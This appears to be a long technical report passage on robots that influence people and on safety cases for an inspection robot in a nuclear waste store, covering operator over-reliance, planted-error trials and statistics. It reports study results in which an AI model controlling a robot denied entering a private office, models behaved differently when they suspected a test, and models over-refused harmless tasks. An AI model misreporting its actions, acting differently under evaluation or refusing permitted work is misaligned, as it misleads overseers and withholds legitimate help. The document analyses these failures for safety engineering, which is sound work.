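Pandya and colleagues also tested SLIDE with simulated people who behaved differently from those it was trained on. A stubborn person, who never switched objects, made almost no difference to the results. The robot collided in 1.8% of trials and took 2.0 seconds on average. The results barely changed because the limits account for several possible responses, which usually included the person carrying on as before.

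The collision rate doubled to 3.8% with an adversarial person, who always reached for the object that seemed to be the robot's goal. Pandya and colleagues find it promising that the rate didn't rise catastrophically. That's fair for a research prototype, but a doubling would matter a great deal in a safety case. The test was also fairly mild, because the adversary still reached smoothly for one of the four objects, while real people drop things, turn round to answer a colleague, or reach across the table for a pen. The paper doesn't report how the robust controller did against the same adversary, so it's unclear how many of these collisions a more cautious robot would have avoided.

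One remedy is for the robot to track how well its model of the person is working. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* treats the person's rationality, and the influence between person and robot, as hidden quantities to infer from behaviour. The robot estimates how closely the person is following the model and uses the estimate to decide which human actions to allow for. If the person stops behaving as expected, the robot should allow for a wider range of actions. Pandya and colleagues suggest a similar extension to SLIDE, a hybrid that would switch to the robust controller when predictions prove poor.

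Adjusting the robot's confidence to match how accurate its recent predictions have been should help with somebody who is consistently unusual. It helps less with somebody who behaves normally for an hour and then lunges for a falling mug, because the robot's confidence will be highest just before the lunge. The robot therefore probably needs a minimum allowance for surprises, which it keeps however accurate its predictions have been.

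The diamond-collecting robot used low confidence differently. It normally chose a diamond that let the person keep to their own choice. But if none of the possible goals explained the person's movements well, the software treated the person as undecided, and the robot started to lead by choosing the diamond that required the least travel for the two of them.

This was a sensible rule for a game in which both players knew all the possible goals. It could be dangerous in a waste store, where the robot may also be unable to interpret an operator's behaviour because the operator has noticed something missing from its model, such as water dripping onto a container. If the robot started to lead then, it would be steering the operator when it understood them least. For a safety function, low confidence should make the robot more cautious or prompt it to ask the operator.

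### Actions, goals and strategies

SLIDE is part of a larger project by Ravi Pandya at Carnegie Mellon University. His thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025), begins with safe robot control when a person's intent is uncertain. It then covers action-directed, goal-directed and strategy-directed influence, and finally combines influence and safety, first for robots and then for language models.

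The three levels differ in what the robot changes about the person. Roughly, action-directed influence affects the person's next movement, as when a robot arm edges forward and the person's hand slows down. Goal-directed influence affects what the person is trying to reach, as when they go for a mug instead of a bottle. Strategy-directed influence affects how the person approaches the whole task, as when they learn to always leave the bottles to the robot.

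The inspection robot might also influence its operator at each of these levels. It might prompt the operator to open one photograph (an action), to recheck all of yesterday's wet welds (a goal), or to habitually accept anything marked 95% (a strategy). The habit would do the most damage and be the hardest to notice in any single report. Pandya's thesis concentrates on single interactions and leaves repeated ones largely to future research, so its safety results don't cover habits that take months to form.

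### People who get used to the robot

The first experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* show how quickly a robot's influence can wear off when people meet it repeatedly. Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator met an autonomous car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's software rewarded it for slowing people down without a collision, and was designed on the assumption that people would respond to the same manoeuvre in the same way every time. People often gave way at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car more often and the drivers in the simulator got further along the road.

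The framework replaces the fixed model of the person with one that changes at two speeds. The person has a current strategy, such as driving defensively, and rules for changing it, such as slowing down if the robot car cuts in. The rules can also change, but more slowly. A driver whom the car has cut off ten times may start to speed up instead. The robot can see where the cars are but has to infer the strategy and the rules from what the driver does. It then chooses actions based on how they will affect both the current encounter and later ones. The exact calculation becomes unmanageable for complicated tasks, so designers have to simplify it.

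Twenty people then drove against three versions of the car, meeting each version 30 times on the highway and 30 times at the intersection. One version used the fixed model, one used the fixed model with random noise added to its actions, and one used the new framework. All three influenced people at first, but only the new version kept influencing them. It still crossed the intersection ahead of drivers at the end, and had fewer collisions there than the other two. On the highway it had about as many collisions as the noisy version.

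The new car seems to have kept its effect partly by being unpredictable. Drivers rated it less predictable than the other two and felt that it changed their own driving more. In a related experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone whose software rewarded it for keeping them uncertain about its aims. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was close. It had to back off much less than a drone with the fixed model.

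This result is uncomfortable for assurance because people who can predict a robot can work around it, which weakens its influence but is also how they stay in control. A drone that sometimes gives way only at the last moment might well keep its right of way because people are nervous of it. Such a drone would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires autonomous machines, where relevant, to explain what they are going to do.

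### From movements to beliefs

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) extends Pandya's earlier work to language models. It comes closer to the operator's problem because the machine can act only through what it tells someone. The paper presents a guardrail, software that monitors an AI system and corrects its output. Most guardrails for language models block text that looks harmful. This one learned from consequences, such as whether a simulated car hit something, and suggested a safer action instead of just refusing.

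In one test, the guardrail acted as a "backseat driver", giving advice in ordinary sentences to another language model that controlled the car. Without advice, the driver reached the goal safely in 45% of runs and failed, for example by hitting an obstacle, in 55%. When the guardrail gave advice on detecting danger, 64% of runs succeeded and 25% failed. Another driver was told to listen only to advice that seemed particularly urgent. Its failure rate fell from 68% to 57% with the guardrail, which adapted by stressing the danger and putting the recommended action in capital letters.

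The researchers had included the correct action in the guardrail's instructions, so the test mainly measured whether it could get the driver to take good advice. The inspection robot, by contrast, can't identify which of its verdicts are wrong, so if it had learned to use capital letters whenever an operator hesitated, it would use them for its mistakes too. In another test, the guardrail controlled the car itself and had to judge danger from a written description of the scene. It identified only 56% of the actions from which it would then fail to recover.

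The same difficulty arises if engineers apply the reach-avoid game to the waste store. The failure state would be "the weld is cracked and the operator believes it is sound". To calculate $g$, the robot would need to have detected the crack, in which case it would have reported it. It would also need data on the operator's belief, which no sensor measures directly. A predictor would also have little data to learn from, because a missed crack, unlike a collision, may stay hidden for years.

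One part of SLIDE does carry over: using a prediction to narrow the range of human behavior the controller must allow for, then checking that prediction against what the person does. To allow for the worst possible operator, the site's software had to require a proper check of 89% of reports. If the operator skips at most 20% of the optional checks, as predicted, requiring checks on 44% meets the target. But if the operator has drifted to skipping 60%, 4 errors per 1,000 get through, twice the target. The software could compare its prediction with the log after every shift and go back to 89% when the operator skips more than predicted.

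Engineers may be able to notice that a robot's influence is growing without a detailed model of the operator. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) measures influence by transfer entropy, which is roughly how much knowing what one party has just done improves a prediction of what the other will do next, beyond what the other's own past actions already predict. *Enhancing Human-Robot Interaction by Detecting and Modulating Information Flows* (Jiang, 2025) uses the same measure to detect subtle signals when people follow someone or hand over an object, and to train robots to influence such interactions helpfully. At the waste store, one could calculate how much the robot's wording helps to predict whether the operator opens the photograph. A rising figure would be a warning, but it wouldn't show whether the influence was good or bad,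 because an operator who checks exactly the reports that the robot flags as doubtful would also produce a high figure.

### Should a robot steer people on purpose?

The best argument for deliberate steering is that robots can influence people even when their software ignores the effect. In the diamond game, one robot went for the nearest diamond without modeling the person. People said this robot made them change their choice more often than the robot designed to influence them (3.7 against 2.7 on a five-point scale). A designer who models the effect can at least try to limit it. Steering can also prevent harm directly, as when a car gets a speeding driver to slow down.

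It is less clear from the diamond game whether steering makes people work better. Pandya and colleagues found that teams collected an average of 18.9 diamonds with the simple robot, 17.1 with the steering robot, and 15.2 with a third robot that tried to stay out of the person's way. The simple robot probably did well because people could see at once what it was going to do. Yet 47% of people ranked the steering robot first and only 19% the simple one, so a designer who relied on people's preferences would have picked the steering robot even though teams collected fewer diamonds with it than with the simple one.

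The case against steering people depends partly on whose purpose it serves. In the long-term experiments, the autonomous car's objective was to slow people down, while the people earned points for making progress. A road authority might approve of that objective, but the same method would work for a company that wanted its cars to get through junctions first, because the mathematics is the same for a good objective as for a selfish one.

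A more serious objection for a supervising operator is that the robot would be steering the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. SLIDE makes the robot as fast as possible within a safety limit. The equivalent for the waste store would be to clear reports as fast as possible while keeping undetected errors below 2 in 1,000. Operators clear reports fastest when they rarely check them, so the software would tend to reduce checking until the error rate reached the limit. That would conflict with the ALARP rule, under which meeting the target isn't enough.

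Steering therefore seems much easier to justify in the aisle than in the control room. The robot in the aisle can detect the failure it is meant to avoid, and can stop if the worker doesn't respond as predicted. In the control room, the robot should steer the operator only towards looking at the evidence, and should do so openly, which also keeps the nudge from becoming manipulation.

Even a helpful prompt may lose its effect, as the car's manoeuvres did within a few dozen encounters. By the second week, an operator might stop noticing a reminder to look closely at wet welds. The long-term experiments suggest that some unpredictability would help, and this needn't involve hiding the robot's aims. The software could choose at random which reports need a full check before the operator can accept them. The site could tell operators about this rule, and they still wouldn't know which report would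 be chosen next.

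## Testing the robot and its operators together

Every calculation for the waste store so far has included a guess about how often operators skip checks or defer to the robot, which a trial can replace with measurements. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test of an AI model as checking whether the model did the right thing with a given input. A trial for this safety case has to check whether the robot and the operator together did the right thing, especially when the robot was wrong.

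### Designing the trial

In the simplest useful design, operators do their normal work while the trial team replaces a few of the robot's correct reports with wrong ones. The team can't wait for real errors, because they are rare and nobody knows about the ones that everyone misses. With 40 reports a shift and one planted error per 100 reports, an operator receives ten planted errors in 25 shifts. In about five weeks, ten operators would receive the 100 planted errors on which the site's pass mark is based.

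Planting one error in every ten reports would let the team finish in three shifts, but operators would notice that the robot is bad at its job and learn to check it. If that happens, the share of wrong reports they accept will fall as the trial goes on. The team can also test for this by giving some operators more planted errors than others. If the operators who meet more errors catch a larger share of them, the trial's average catch rate is too high for a robot that errs once in 100 reports.

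Planted errors should also resemble the robot's own. The best source is its past mistakes on welds that an inspector has since examined by hand. If the team plants wide cracks that the robot would never miss, operators will catch more of the planted errors than of the real ones that turn up in a later audit. A worse sign is an operator who rejects planted reports without opening the photographs, because something else, such as an odd file name, has given them away. (The team also has to intercept every decision on a planted report before anyone acts on it.)

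Operators who suspect a test will be more careful than usual. Alt (2026) had this problem in *SayDo* with AI models that control robots. When early versions of his test presented a hazard straight away, the models often suspected they were being tested, so he put one or two ordinary jobs first. Suspicion still seemed to matter, as one model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

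Wagner warns that word of a staged emergency can spread quickly round a university, and advises finishing such experiments within a few days. A five-week trial in a control room is too long to follow that advice. Since the operators will know from the start that some reports are planted, the team should check whether their behaviour stabilises after the first week or so.

To separate the robot's influence from the difficulty of the cracks, the team should also have operators judge some of the photographs without the robot's report. If operators miss 10% of the cracks when working alone and 28% when the robot has reported the weld as sound, the wrong report accounts for the extra 18 percentage points. Each operator should work both with and without the report, so that differences in skill even out, but should never see the same weld twice. The comparison fails if the cracks are so obvious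 that nobody misses them or so faint that nobody finds them, because the results will then look alike however much the robot influences people on cracks of intermediate difficulty. Success rates near 100% or zero among operators working alone would reveal this problem.

The software should log when operators open and close each photograph, and every decision and change of mind. If an operator opens photographs for only a second or two and catches no more errors than without them, those openings don't count as checks. Questionnaires can help show why people accepted reports, such as whether they trusted the robot or wanted to go home. But a question about trust in the middle of a shift may remind people to check. To test for this, the team could question half the operators during the shift and the other half only at the end, then see whether the first group opened more photographs.

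The participants should be the people who will do the job, on their usual shifts, including nights. Volunteers may be unusually keen, and a supplier's own staff know too much about the robot. The site can compare how often participants and other operators opened photographs before the trial. If the participants already opened them much more often, their results won't represent the other operators.

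The trial has to last long enough for habits to form. In the cat experiment, people were still cutting back on checks in the third week, so a one-day trial would have measured them only when they were most careful. The team should plot the share of wrong reports that operators accept each week. If that share is still rising at the end, the trial was too short. The final week's share is then a better estimate of future behavior than the average, but it is probably still too low.

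### Measures of reliance

A trust scale asks operators to rate statements such as "I can depend on this robot", perhaps from 1 to 7. It takes little effort to use and may reveal a change in attitude before behaviour changes, but nobody can say whether a score of 5.8 is too high. Asking operators how many of the robot's next 100 reports on wet welds will be wrong would be more useful, because the team can compare their answers with the actual number. However, even an accurate answer wouldn't show what the operator does with the reports.

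The agreement rate is the share of the robot's reports that an operator accepts. Benk and Sokol (2026) note in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have linked how often people follow an AI system's advice to both well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Suppose three operators each review 100 reports, of which 10 are wrong.

| Operator | Right reports accepted (of 90) | Wrong reports accepted (of 10) | Agreement rate |
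|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Ben | 85 | 5 | 90% |
| Carol | 80 | 10 | 90% |

Asha's reliance on the robot is perfect, while Carol accepts every error and overrules only correct reports, yet they have the same agreement rate. The operators' shares of correct final decisions differ here (100%, 90% and 80%), but only because the robot is wrong so often. If the robot were wrong once in 100 reports, an operator who accepted every report without looking would be right 99% of the time.

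The site's outcome requirement allows an operator to accept at most 20% of wrong reports and overrule at most 2% of right ones. Asha meets both limits, and Ben and Carol meet neither.

Alt's tests of robot controllers show why the second limit matters. He paired each hazardous task with a harmless twin. Two OpenAI models acted unsafely in at most 10% of the hazardous runs in any setting, but when they controlled the simulated robot, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished. Some of this was due to failed movements in the simulator, but much of it was due to excessive caution.

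How quickly an operator intervenes matters when the robot is moving. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes physical experiments that measure how long people take to act after an unexpected smoke alarm, as well as their speed and their distance from the robot. In a control room, it is harder to decide when to start timing. If the robot drifts towards a container without setting off an alarm, timing should begin when the drift first becomes visible on the screen.

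Average takeover times can mislead because they leave out operators who never intervene. Suppose the robot will hit the container in eight seconds. Five operators take over after four seconds, and five don't notice. The recorded average is four seconds, which seems soon enough, but the robot would still hit the container in half the trials. A better measure is the share of operators who take over in time for the robot to stop. The team should also count unnecessary takeovers, such as when an operator steers the robot back into debris it was avoiding.

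### Is calibration the right target?

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied trust calibration well beyond the problems it suits. Calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the machine, and a decision whose aims and options are already settled. They describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the tool's answer, but should not have chosen a path by its length.

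Most of this criticism doesn't apply to judging a weld, because a weld is either cracked or sound, and an inspector can usually find out which by cutting it open or testing it with ultrasound. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems like this. They argue that more careful definitions of reliance don't extend it to harder cases, because the available definitions assume known goals and probabilities, and so work only once someone has defined the problem.

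The criticism does apply to the rest of the operator's job. Deciding whether to send a repair crew today means weighing the crew's radiation dose against the chance that a crack will grow, and two sensible people could disagree. Benk and Sokol also point out that an AI system can change its user's goals, and with them the standard for judging the system. After six months of accepting and rejecting reports, an operator may see the job as clearing reports instead of looking after containers. The measures in the previous section would all miss this change because they concern the robot's reports or movements. Testers should therefore include problems that the robot does not report, such as a skipped container or water dripping behind a sound weld in a photograph, and count how many operators raise them.

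Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to measure calibration while people worked. Fifteen people used a chatbot, rather than a robot, for hiring, financial or legal tasks over 144 recorded steps, while a hidden observer sometimes made its answers worse or better. The software kept two scores between 0 and 1. One estimated how trustworthy the chatbot was, based on the observer's judgements. The other estimated how much the person trusted it, based mostly on whether they accepted its answers and partly on their ratings. If the gap between the scores exceeded a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the software displayed a warning.

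The person's trust score didn't change after 16 of the 25 planted flaws. People may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and not minded, and the score can't show which. Warnings had little effect by themselves. When overtrusting users got only the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes," their trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. This suggests that on-screen text alone may not be enough to manage automation bias.

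The scores have serious problems, several of which Ding and colleagues report. The chatbot's score started at 0.925, its language model's result on a general knowledge exam, so the software classed all fifteen people as undertrusting before they had asked anything. The software also lowered the chatbot's score before the person had seen the flawed answer, so even someone about to spot the flaw could appear to overtrust the chatbot for a step.

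Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap all six times that the software had detected overtrust, but it did so by raising the chatbot's score. The person's trust also went up in three of the six cases. A site that used such a gap as its safety measure could therefore improve it without making any operator more careful. Ding and colleagues conclude that the test for miscalibration should use the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two scores. For the waste store, that evidence is how many planted errors operators accept for each kind of weld.

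### How many operators a trial needs

Suppose each of *n* operators meets one planted error, and none of them accepts it. The true acceptance rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that nobody accepts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p* the expression is close to $e^{-np}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, so

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

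If none of 60 operators accepts such an error, the upper bound is 3/60, so the test supports the claim that operators accept under 5% of these errors. Supporting a claim of under 1% takes about 300 operators, more than most nuclear sites could find.

A trial that allows no acceptances is also hard to pass. Even if operators accept only 1% of wrong reports, far below the 5% claimed, a trial with 60 operators has a 45% chance of at least one acceptance. Allowing one acceptance raises the number of operators needed to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. The team has to choose the number of operators before the trial starts. If it keeps adding operators after each failure until the trial passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

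For the site's limit of 20%, a trial of 14 operators would be enough if none of them accepted a wrong report. But a group that accepts 10% of wrong reports, and so should pass, would pass this trial less than a quarter of the time, compared with seven times in eight for the larger trial with its pass mark of 13.

Sixty planted errors should go to 60 different operators, one each, rather than to six operators who get ten each. Suppose that 5% of all operators accept every error and the rest accept none, so the true acceptance rate is 5%. A test of 60 operators has a 5% chance of including nobody who accepts every error, but a test of six has a 74% chance. If that happened with six operators, none of the 60 errors would be accepted, and an analyst who counted 60 independent results would report that operators accept under 5% of errors.

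The usual correction divides the number of results by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of planted errors per operator and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same operator. If *ρ* is 0.3, the site's 100 planted errors, ten for each of ten operators, count as about 27 independent ones. The pass mark would have to drop from 13 to roughly 7. Nobody knows *ρ* before the trial, so a cautious team would recruit more operators and give each one fewer errors.

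The same applies to the welds. If all ten operators see the same ten errors, the results may reflect those ten photographs more than wrong reports in general. Alt handled this well in his robot tests. He had 11,480 runs but only eleven tasks, so he based his uncertainty estimate on the tasks rather than the runs. His main result was an increase of 33 percentage points in unsafe actions, with a wide plausible range of 22 to 43.

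A trial comparing operators with and without the robot's reports needs more judgements to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed cracks from 10% to 28%, the team needs about 70 independent judgements in each condition, compared with about 680 for a rise from 10% to 15%. A small trial that finds "no significant effect" is therefore very weak evidence that the robot has no influence, so the safety case should report the upper end of the plausible range for the effect.

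### Trials in virtual reality

Physical trials of emergencies are difficult to stage and usually small. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) studied 14 people. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) calls running such experiments a "daunting task", which is partly why the team was building a virtual version. Virtual trials are cheaper to repeat, but they are useful as evidence only if people behave roughly as they would in a real building.

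*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared a real robot-guided evacuation with the same evacuation in a matching virtual building. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans beforehand so that they couldn't quietly change the analysis to suit the results. In both versions, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm went off. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although they knew of closer ones. The real and virtual groups closely matched in which exit they chose, how long they took and how much they trusted the robot.

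This makes it more reasonable to take virtual evacuations such as the one at Merced seriously. It doesn't show that people would behave the same way in a real fire, because the physical version was also an experiment. Agreement in one scenario also may not extend to another. The robot at Merced led people towards flames or gunfire, and following it there is much stranger than following a robot towards a distant exit. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* describes an earlier study of smoke and exit choice in a hotel, with a less immersive simulation, in which virtual and real behaviour matched in some scenarios and differed in others.

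The result matters less for the waste store, because the operator already works at a screen. A simulator can send photographs and reports through the real display, so no headset is needed. It's harder to simulate the boredom of reading the thousandth report, or the knowledge that a missed crack is real. The evacuation study gives no evidence about either, since each person made one decision in a few minutes. The site would do better to run part of the trial in the simulator and part in normal work, with the same planted errors, and compare the results. If operators catch 90% of the errors in the simulator and 70% on the job, the safety case has to use the 70% figure.

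### Why the robot needs its body

The trial also needs realistic reports for operators to read. If the robot uses a general-purpose AI model to write them, a supplier could quickly test the model by typing in descriptions of welds and reading its answers. But these answers may be safer and more honest than those the model gives when it controls a robot.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when given text descriptions of the situations, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

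The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 62% is not an estimate of how often a robot in service would misreport its actions. But the denial is more worrying for a supervising operator than the knife, because the operator might see the robot pick up a knife on camera, and a denial removes the reason to look. The inspection robot could mislead its operator in the same way by reporting that it had photographed all four sides of a container when it had photographed only three.

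*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with hazardous instructions. The researchers asked seven AI models to do things like put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. Missing information doesn't fully explain the gap, because models acting as the robot never refused the burner request even when told what the objects were. Given the same list of objects in text, they refused it in 51 of 70 tests. In the 174 runs on a real robot where a model went along with the burner request, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, so an operator who relied on the robot to point out the danger would have had no warning.

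The gap between chat and robot control varies by model. In Alt's tests, unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm, but the whole increase came from three open-weight models. Two OpenAI models and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable increase. Sun and colleagues tested only closed models, and all refused less often when controlling the robot. Both studies included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their tasks and controls differed in many ways, so it's hard to say why the results disagree, but a supplier can't rely on a reassuring result from somebody else's robot.

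A simulated robot may be good enough for much of this work. When the models in Sun and colleagues' study controlled the position of the robot's grippers, they refused 18% of 612 trials on the real robot and 19% in simulation. When they controlled the individual joints, they refused 41% of 252 trials on the real robot and 31% in simulation, so the site should check at least some of its simulated results on the real machine. These tests can be much quicker than an operator trial, which takes weeks. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes software for running them, reports that each additional model took three to eight hours once the set-up was working.

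The site should therefore test the robot first in a mock-up of the store, with cracked and sound welds, blocked routes and a dirty lens. Separate sensors should record where it goes, so that the team can check the movements it reports. The team should then plant the robot's false reports from this test, with their original wording and photographs, in the operators' trial.

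## Building the safety argument and keeping it valid in service

Results from an operators' trial have to go into a safety case before a regulator can weigh them. The closest published model is Anderson and Dennis's draft safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond. It covers collisions in detail, but no branch of its argument covers the people who act on the survey.

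### What the published draft leaves out

The draft is a set of linked web pages, one for each claim, argument or list of assumptions. Autonomy and Verification's *Other O1.1 Assumptions* limits the draft to risks from the robot's physical presence and movement, excluding risks from collecting, analysing and interpreting data.

This limit makes the comparison of benefits and risks lopsided, though it is reasonable for a first attempt and the list of assumptions openly describes the case as incomplete. In Autonomy and Verification's *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*, the main benefit is data showing clean-up crews where the most significant material lies, so they can go straight to it and spend less time near the pond. If the robot has misidentified the material, a crew may spend that time in the wrong place, and the draft doesn't count this risk. The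 draft does cover the possibility that the robot fails to provide the data, but in that case the crew would at least know it had no map.

The draft's protection against collisions is an example of a strong safeguard. Anderson and Dennis make no safety claim for the machine-learning software that helps the robot recognise obstacles. In the simpler of their two designs, the robot is surrounded by "cat's whiskers" that cut power to the propellers if they touch anything. Anderson and Dennis assume up to two dangerous failures a year from collisions and two from splashes. If the whiskers fail once in 10,000 demands, which they concede would be hard to achieve, that leaves 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 accidents a year. Multiplying the figures is valid because the whiskers work independently of the robot's own sensors and controls.

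An operator who learns about welds from the robot can't count as a guard of this kind. In the draft, Anderson and Dennis warn of one way a machine can weaken its operator's vigilance, which is that a guard that trips too often may encourage the operator to ignore or disable it. The missing branch therefore needs a different justification. If a trial measures the robot and the operator together, the result includes the robot's influence, so nobody has to assume that the two are independent.

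### Adding the operator

Autonomy and Verification's Argument A1.2.2, "All relevant safety requirements have been identified", rests on four claims, and each needs an addition to cover the waste store's operator.

- The site knows the hazards and has a strategy for each. The hazards must now include an operator who believes that a cracked weld is sound, or that a sound one is cracked. This fits easily, because Autonomy and Verification's *Claim C1.2.2.1 The nature of the hazard is known* already asks for hazards from outside the robot.
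- The safety requirements are correct. They must now limit how many wrong reports operators accept and how many correct ones they overrule.
- The robot meets its requirements. This must become a claim about the robot and its operators together.
- The robot operates within an adequate safety management system. McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, argue that a site has to change its system when an autonomous machine arrives, partly because staff may deal with the machine in unsafe ways. Their example is getting too close to it. Believing it too readily belongs on the same list.

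Most of the new material goes under the third claim. The top claim of the added branch could be that no more than 2 weld reports in 1,000 are wrong and go undetected. Three subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | What it states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The robot is wrong in at most 1 report in 100, reports on every container, shows a range with each reading and words its reports the same way for every operator | Welds that inspectors have re-examined by hand; tests in a mock-up; a proof of the display rule; replays under different operators' accounts |
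| Means of checking | The operator has 60 free seconds for each report and can open pictures from a camera that the robot didn't use | Shift logs; a timing study with inspectors; drawings of the second camera's connections |
| Outcome | Operators accept at most 5% of reports without looking properly, miss at most 10% of cracks when they do look, and overrule at most 2% of correct reports | A trial with 60 operators; a photograph test; records of overruled reports |

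Suppose the trial recruited 60 operators from several stores. After some weeks of normal shifts, each received one planted report that described an obviously cracked weld as sound, and none of them accepted it. By the 3/*n* rule, the true acceptance rate is probably no more than 5%. Anyone who looked would have seen these cracks, so the trial mainly measured whether people look. (It can't also have measured how well they see faint cracks. If each operator had a 10% chance of missing the crack, the chance that all 60 would catch it is about 1 in 550.)

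The miss rate comes from a separate test, in which operators judged photographs of welds that the robot had really got wrong, and missed one crack in ten. Together these give at most

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.00145

or 1.45 undetected errors per 1,000 reports, inside the target of 2. The company would still have to show that no further precaution is reasonably practicable.

The outcome subclaim supplies most of the numbers, but the other two are needed because they describe the conditions under which the trial took place. If the site later halves the time for each report, or the supplier gives the robot a warmer voice, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

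### Reasons the claim might be false

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. Anyone can raise one, and the case should record it with a reply, including when the reply is only partly convincing. The branch above faces at least these:

- *The operators knew about the trial.* They did, so they may have been unusually careful. The team can compare how often they opened photographs in the month before the trial and during it. If the two figures are close, this defeater loses most of its force. If operators opened 70% beforehand and 98% during the trial, the 5% is worthless as a guide to normal work.
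- *Operators see a crack but defer to the robot.* Nobody deferred about an obvious crack, but a faint one is different. If operators defer on one in five of the faint cracks they spot, undetected errors reach 3.2 per 1,000. The photograph test must therefore show the robot's false verdict beside each picture, so that the measured 10% includes any deference.
- *The 10% is only an estimate.* If operators missed 20 cracks in 200 photographs, the true rate could plausibly be 14%, which gives 1.83 undetected errors per 1,000. The claim survives, but without much to spare, because it fails at a miss rate of about 16%.
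- *The robot's mistakes fall among the reports that operators skip.* The planted reports can answer this if they match the robot's real mistakes in weld type and stated confidence. If 80% of its mistakes carried a confidence figure of 95%, so should 80% of the planted ones.
- *The robot is wrong more often than 1 time in 100.* Suppose it misjudges 2 dry welds in 1,000 and 2 wet ones in 100. Its average is 1 in 100 when 44% of the welds are wet. In a damp winter when 70% are wet, it errs in 14.6 reports per 1,000, and 2.1 go undetected. The reply is an operating limit, under which the site pauses robot inspections when more than 65% of the welds are wet.
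- *The 60 operators don't represent this store's ten.* In a group of ten, two people who never look would raise undetected errors to 2.8 per 1,000 even if the other eight always looked. A trial at several stores can't rule this out, so the site has to go on testing its own staff.

The last reply depends on work done after the robot enters service. So does the reply to the most serious defeater, that operators will check less once the trial is over.

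### When checking declines

In the cat experiment, weekly checks fell by 28% between the first week and the third. Suppose the operators look at 95% of reports during the trial and later slacken by the same proportion, to 68%. Undetected errors rise to

0.01 × (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.1) = 0.0039

or 3.9 per 1,000. The case fails well before that, once operators skip more than 11% of reports. Yet every document in it would still be accurate, because the trial results correctly describe how people behaved during the trial.

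The branch therefore needs a fourth subclaim, that the site will notice a decline soon enough to act on it. The best evidence is a permanent supply of planted errors. At one planted error in every 100 reports, ten operators receive 100 of them in five weeks, among about 10,000 reports. If these are obvious cracks, like those in the trial, the site could adopt a rule such as this:

| Planted errors accepted, out of 100 | What the site does |
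|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Renews the claim for five weeks |
| 6 to 9 | Forces more checks while it plants another 100 |
| 10 or more | Treats the claim as false and starts a review |

If operators really accept 11% of such errors, the site would wrongly renew the claim about 3% of the time. If they accept 5%, it would start an unnecessary review, also about 3% of the time. If they accept 15%, it would start a review about 94% of the time. These figures again treat each planted error as independent, so the site should also look at each operator's results separately. The site should respond faster if operators suddenly start accepting many more errors, and five acceptances among the 20 planted errors in a single week would be enough to justify that.

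If a review finds a decline, somebody who hasn't seen the robot's verdicts should recheck the photographs since the last good result. At 3.9 per 1,000, operators would have let through 39 wrong reports in those five weeks. Rechecking all 10,000 reports at a minute each would take about 170 hours, which is expensive but possible.

The site also has to keep planting errors at that rate after the trial. Otherwise operators would meet half as many mistakes as they did during it, and the trial would no longer represent their working conditions.

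*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) suggests a more extreme version as "a wild idea", in which AI systems could give control room staff good and bad advice at random to keep them active. Planted errors achieve much of the same effect with less risk, because the software can identify the false reports and correct the operator before anyone acts on them.

### What to log and when to review

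The software should also record how often operators overrule the robot and how long they spend on each photograph. Both are easy to record, but each is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the operators used to overrule 9 wrong reports per 1,000 and now overrule 4. They may be checking less carefully, or the robot may have improved. The planted errors can distinguish the two, because a better robot doesn't change how many of those the operators catch.

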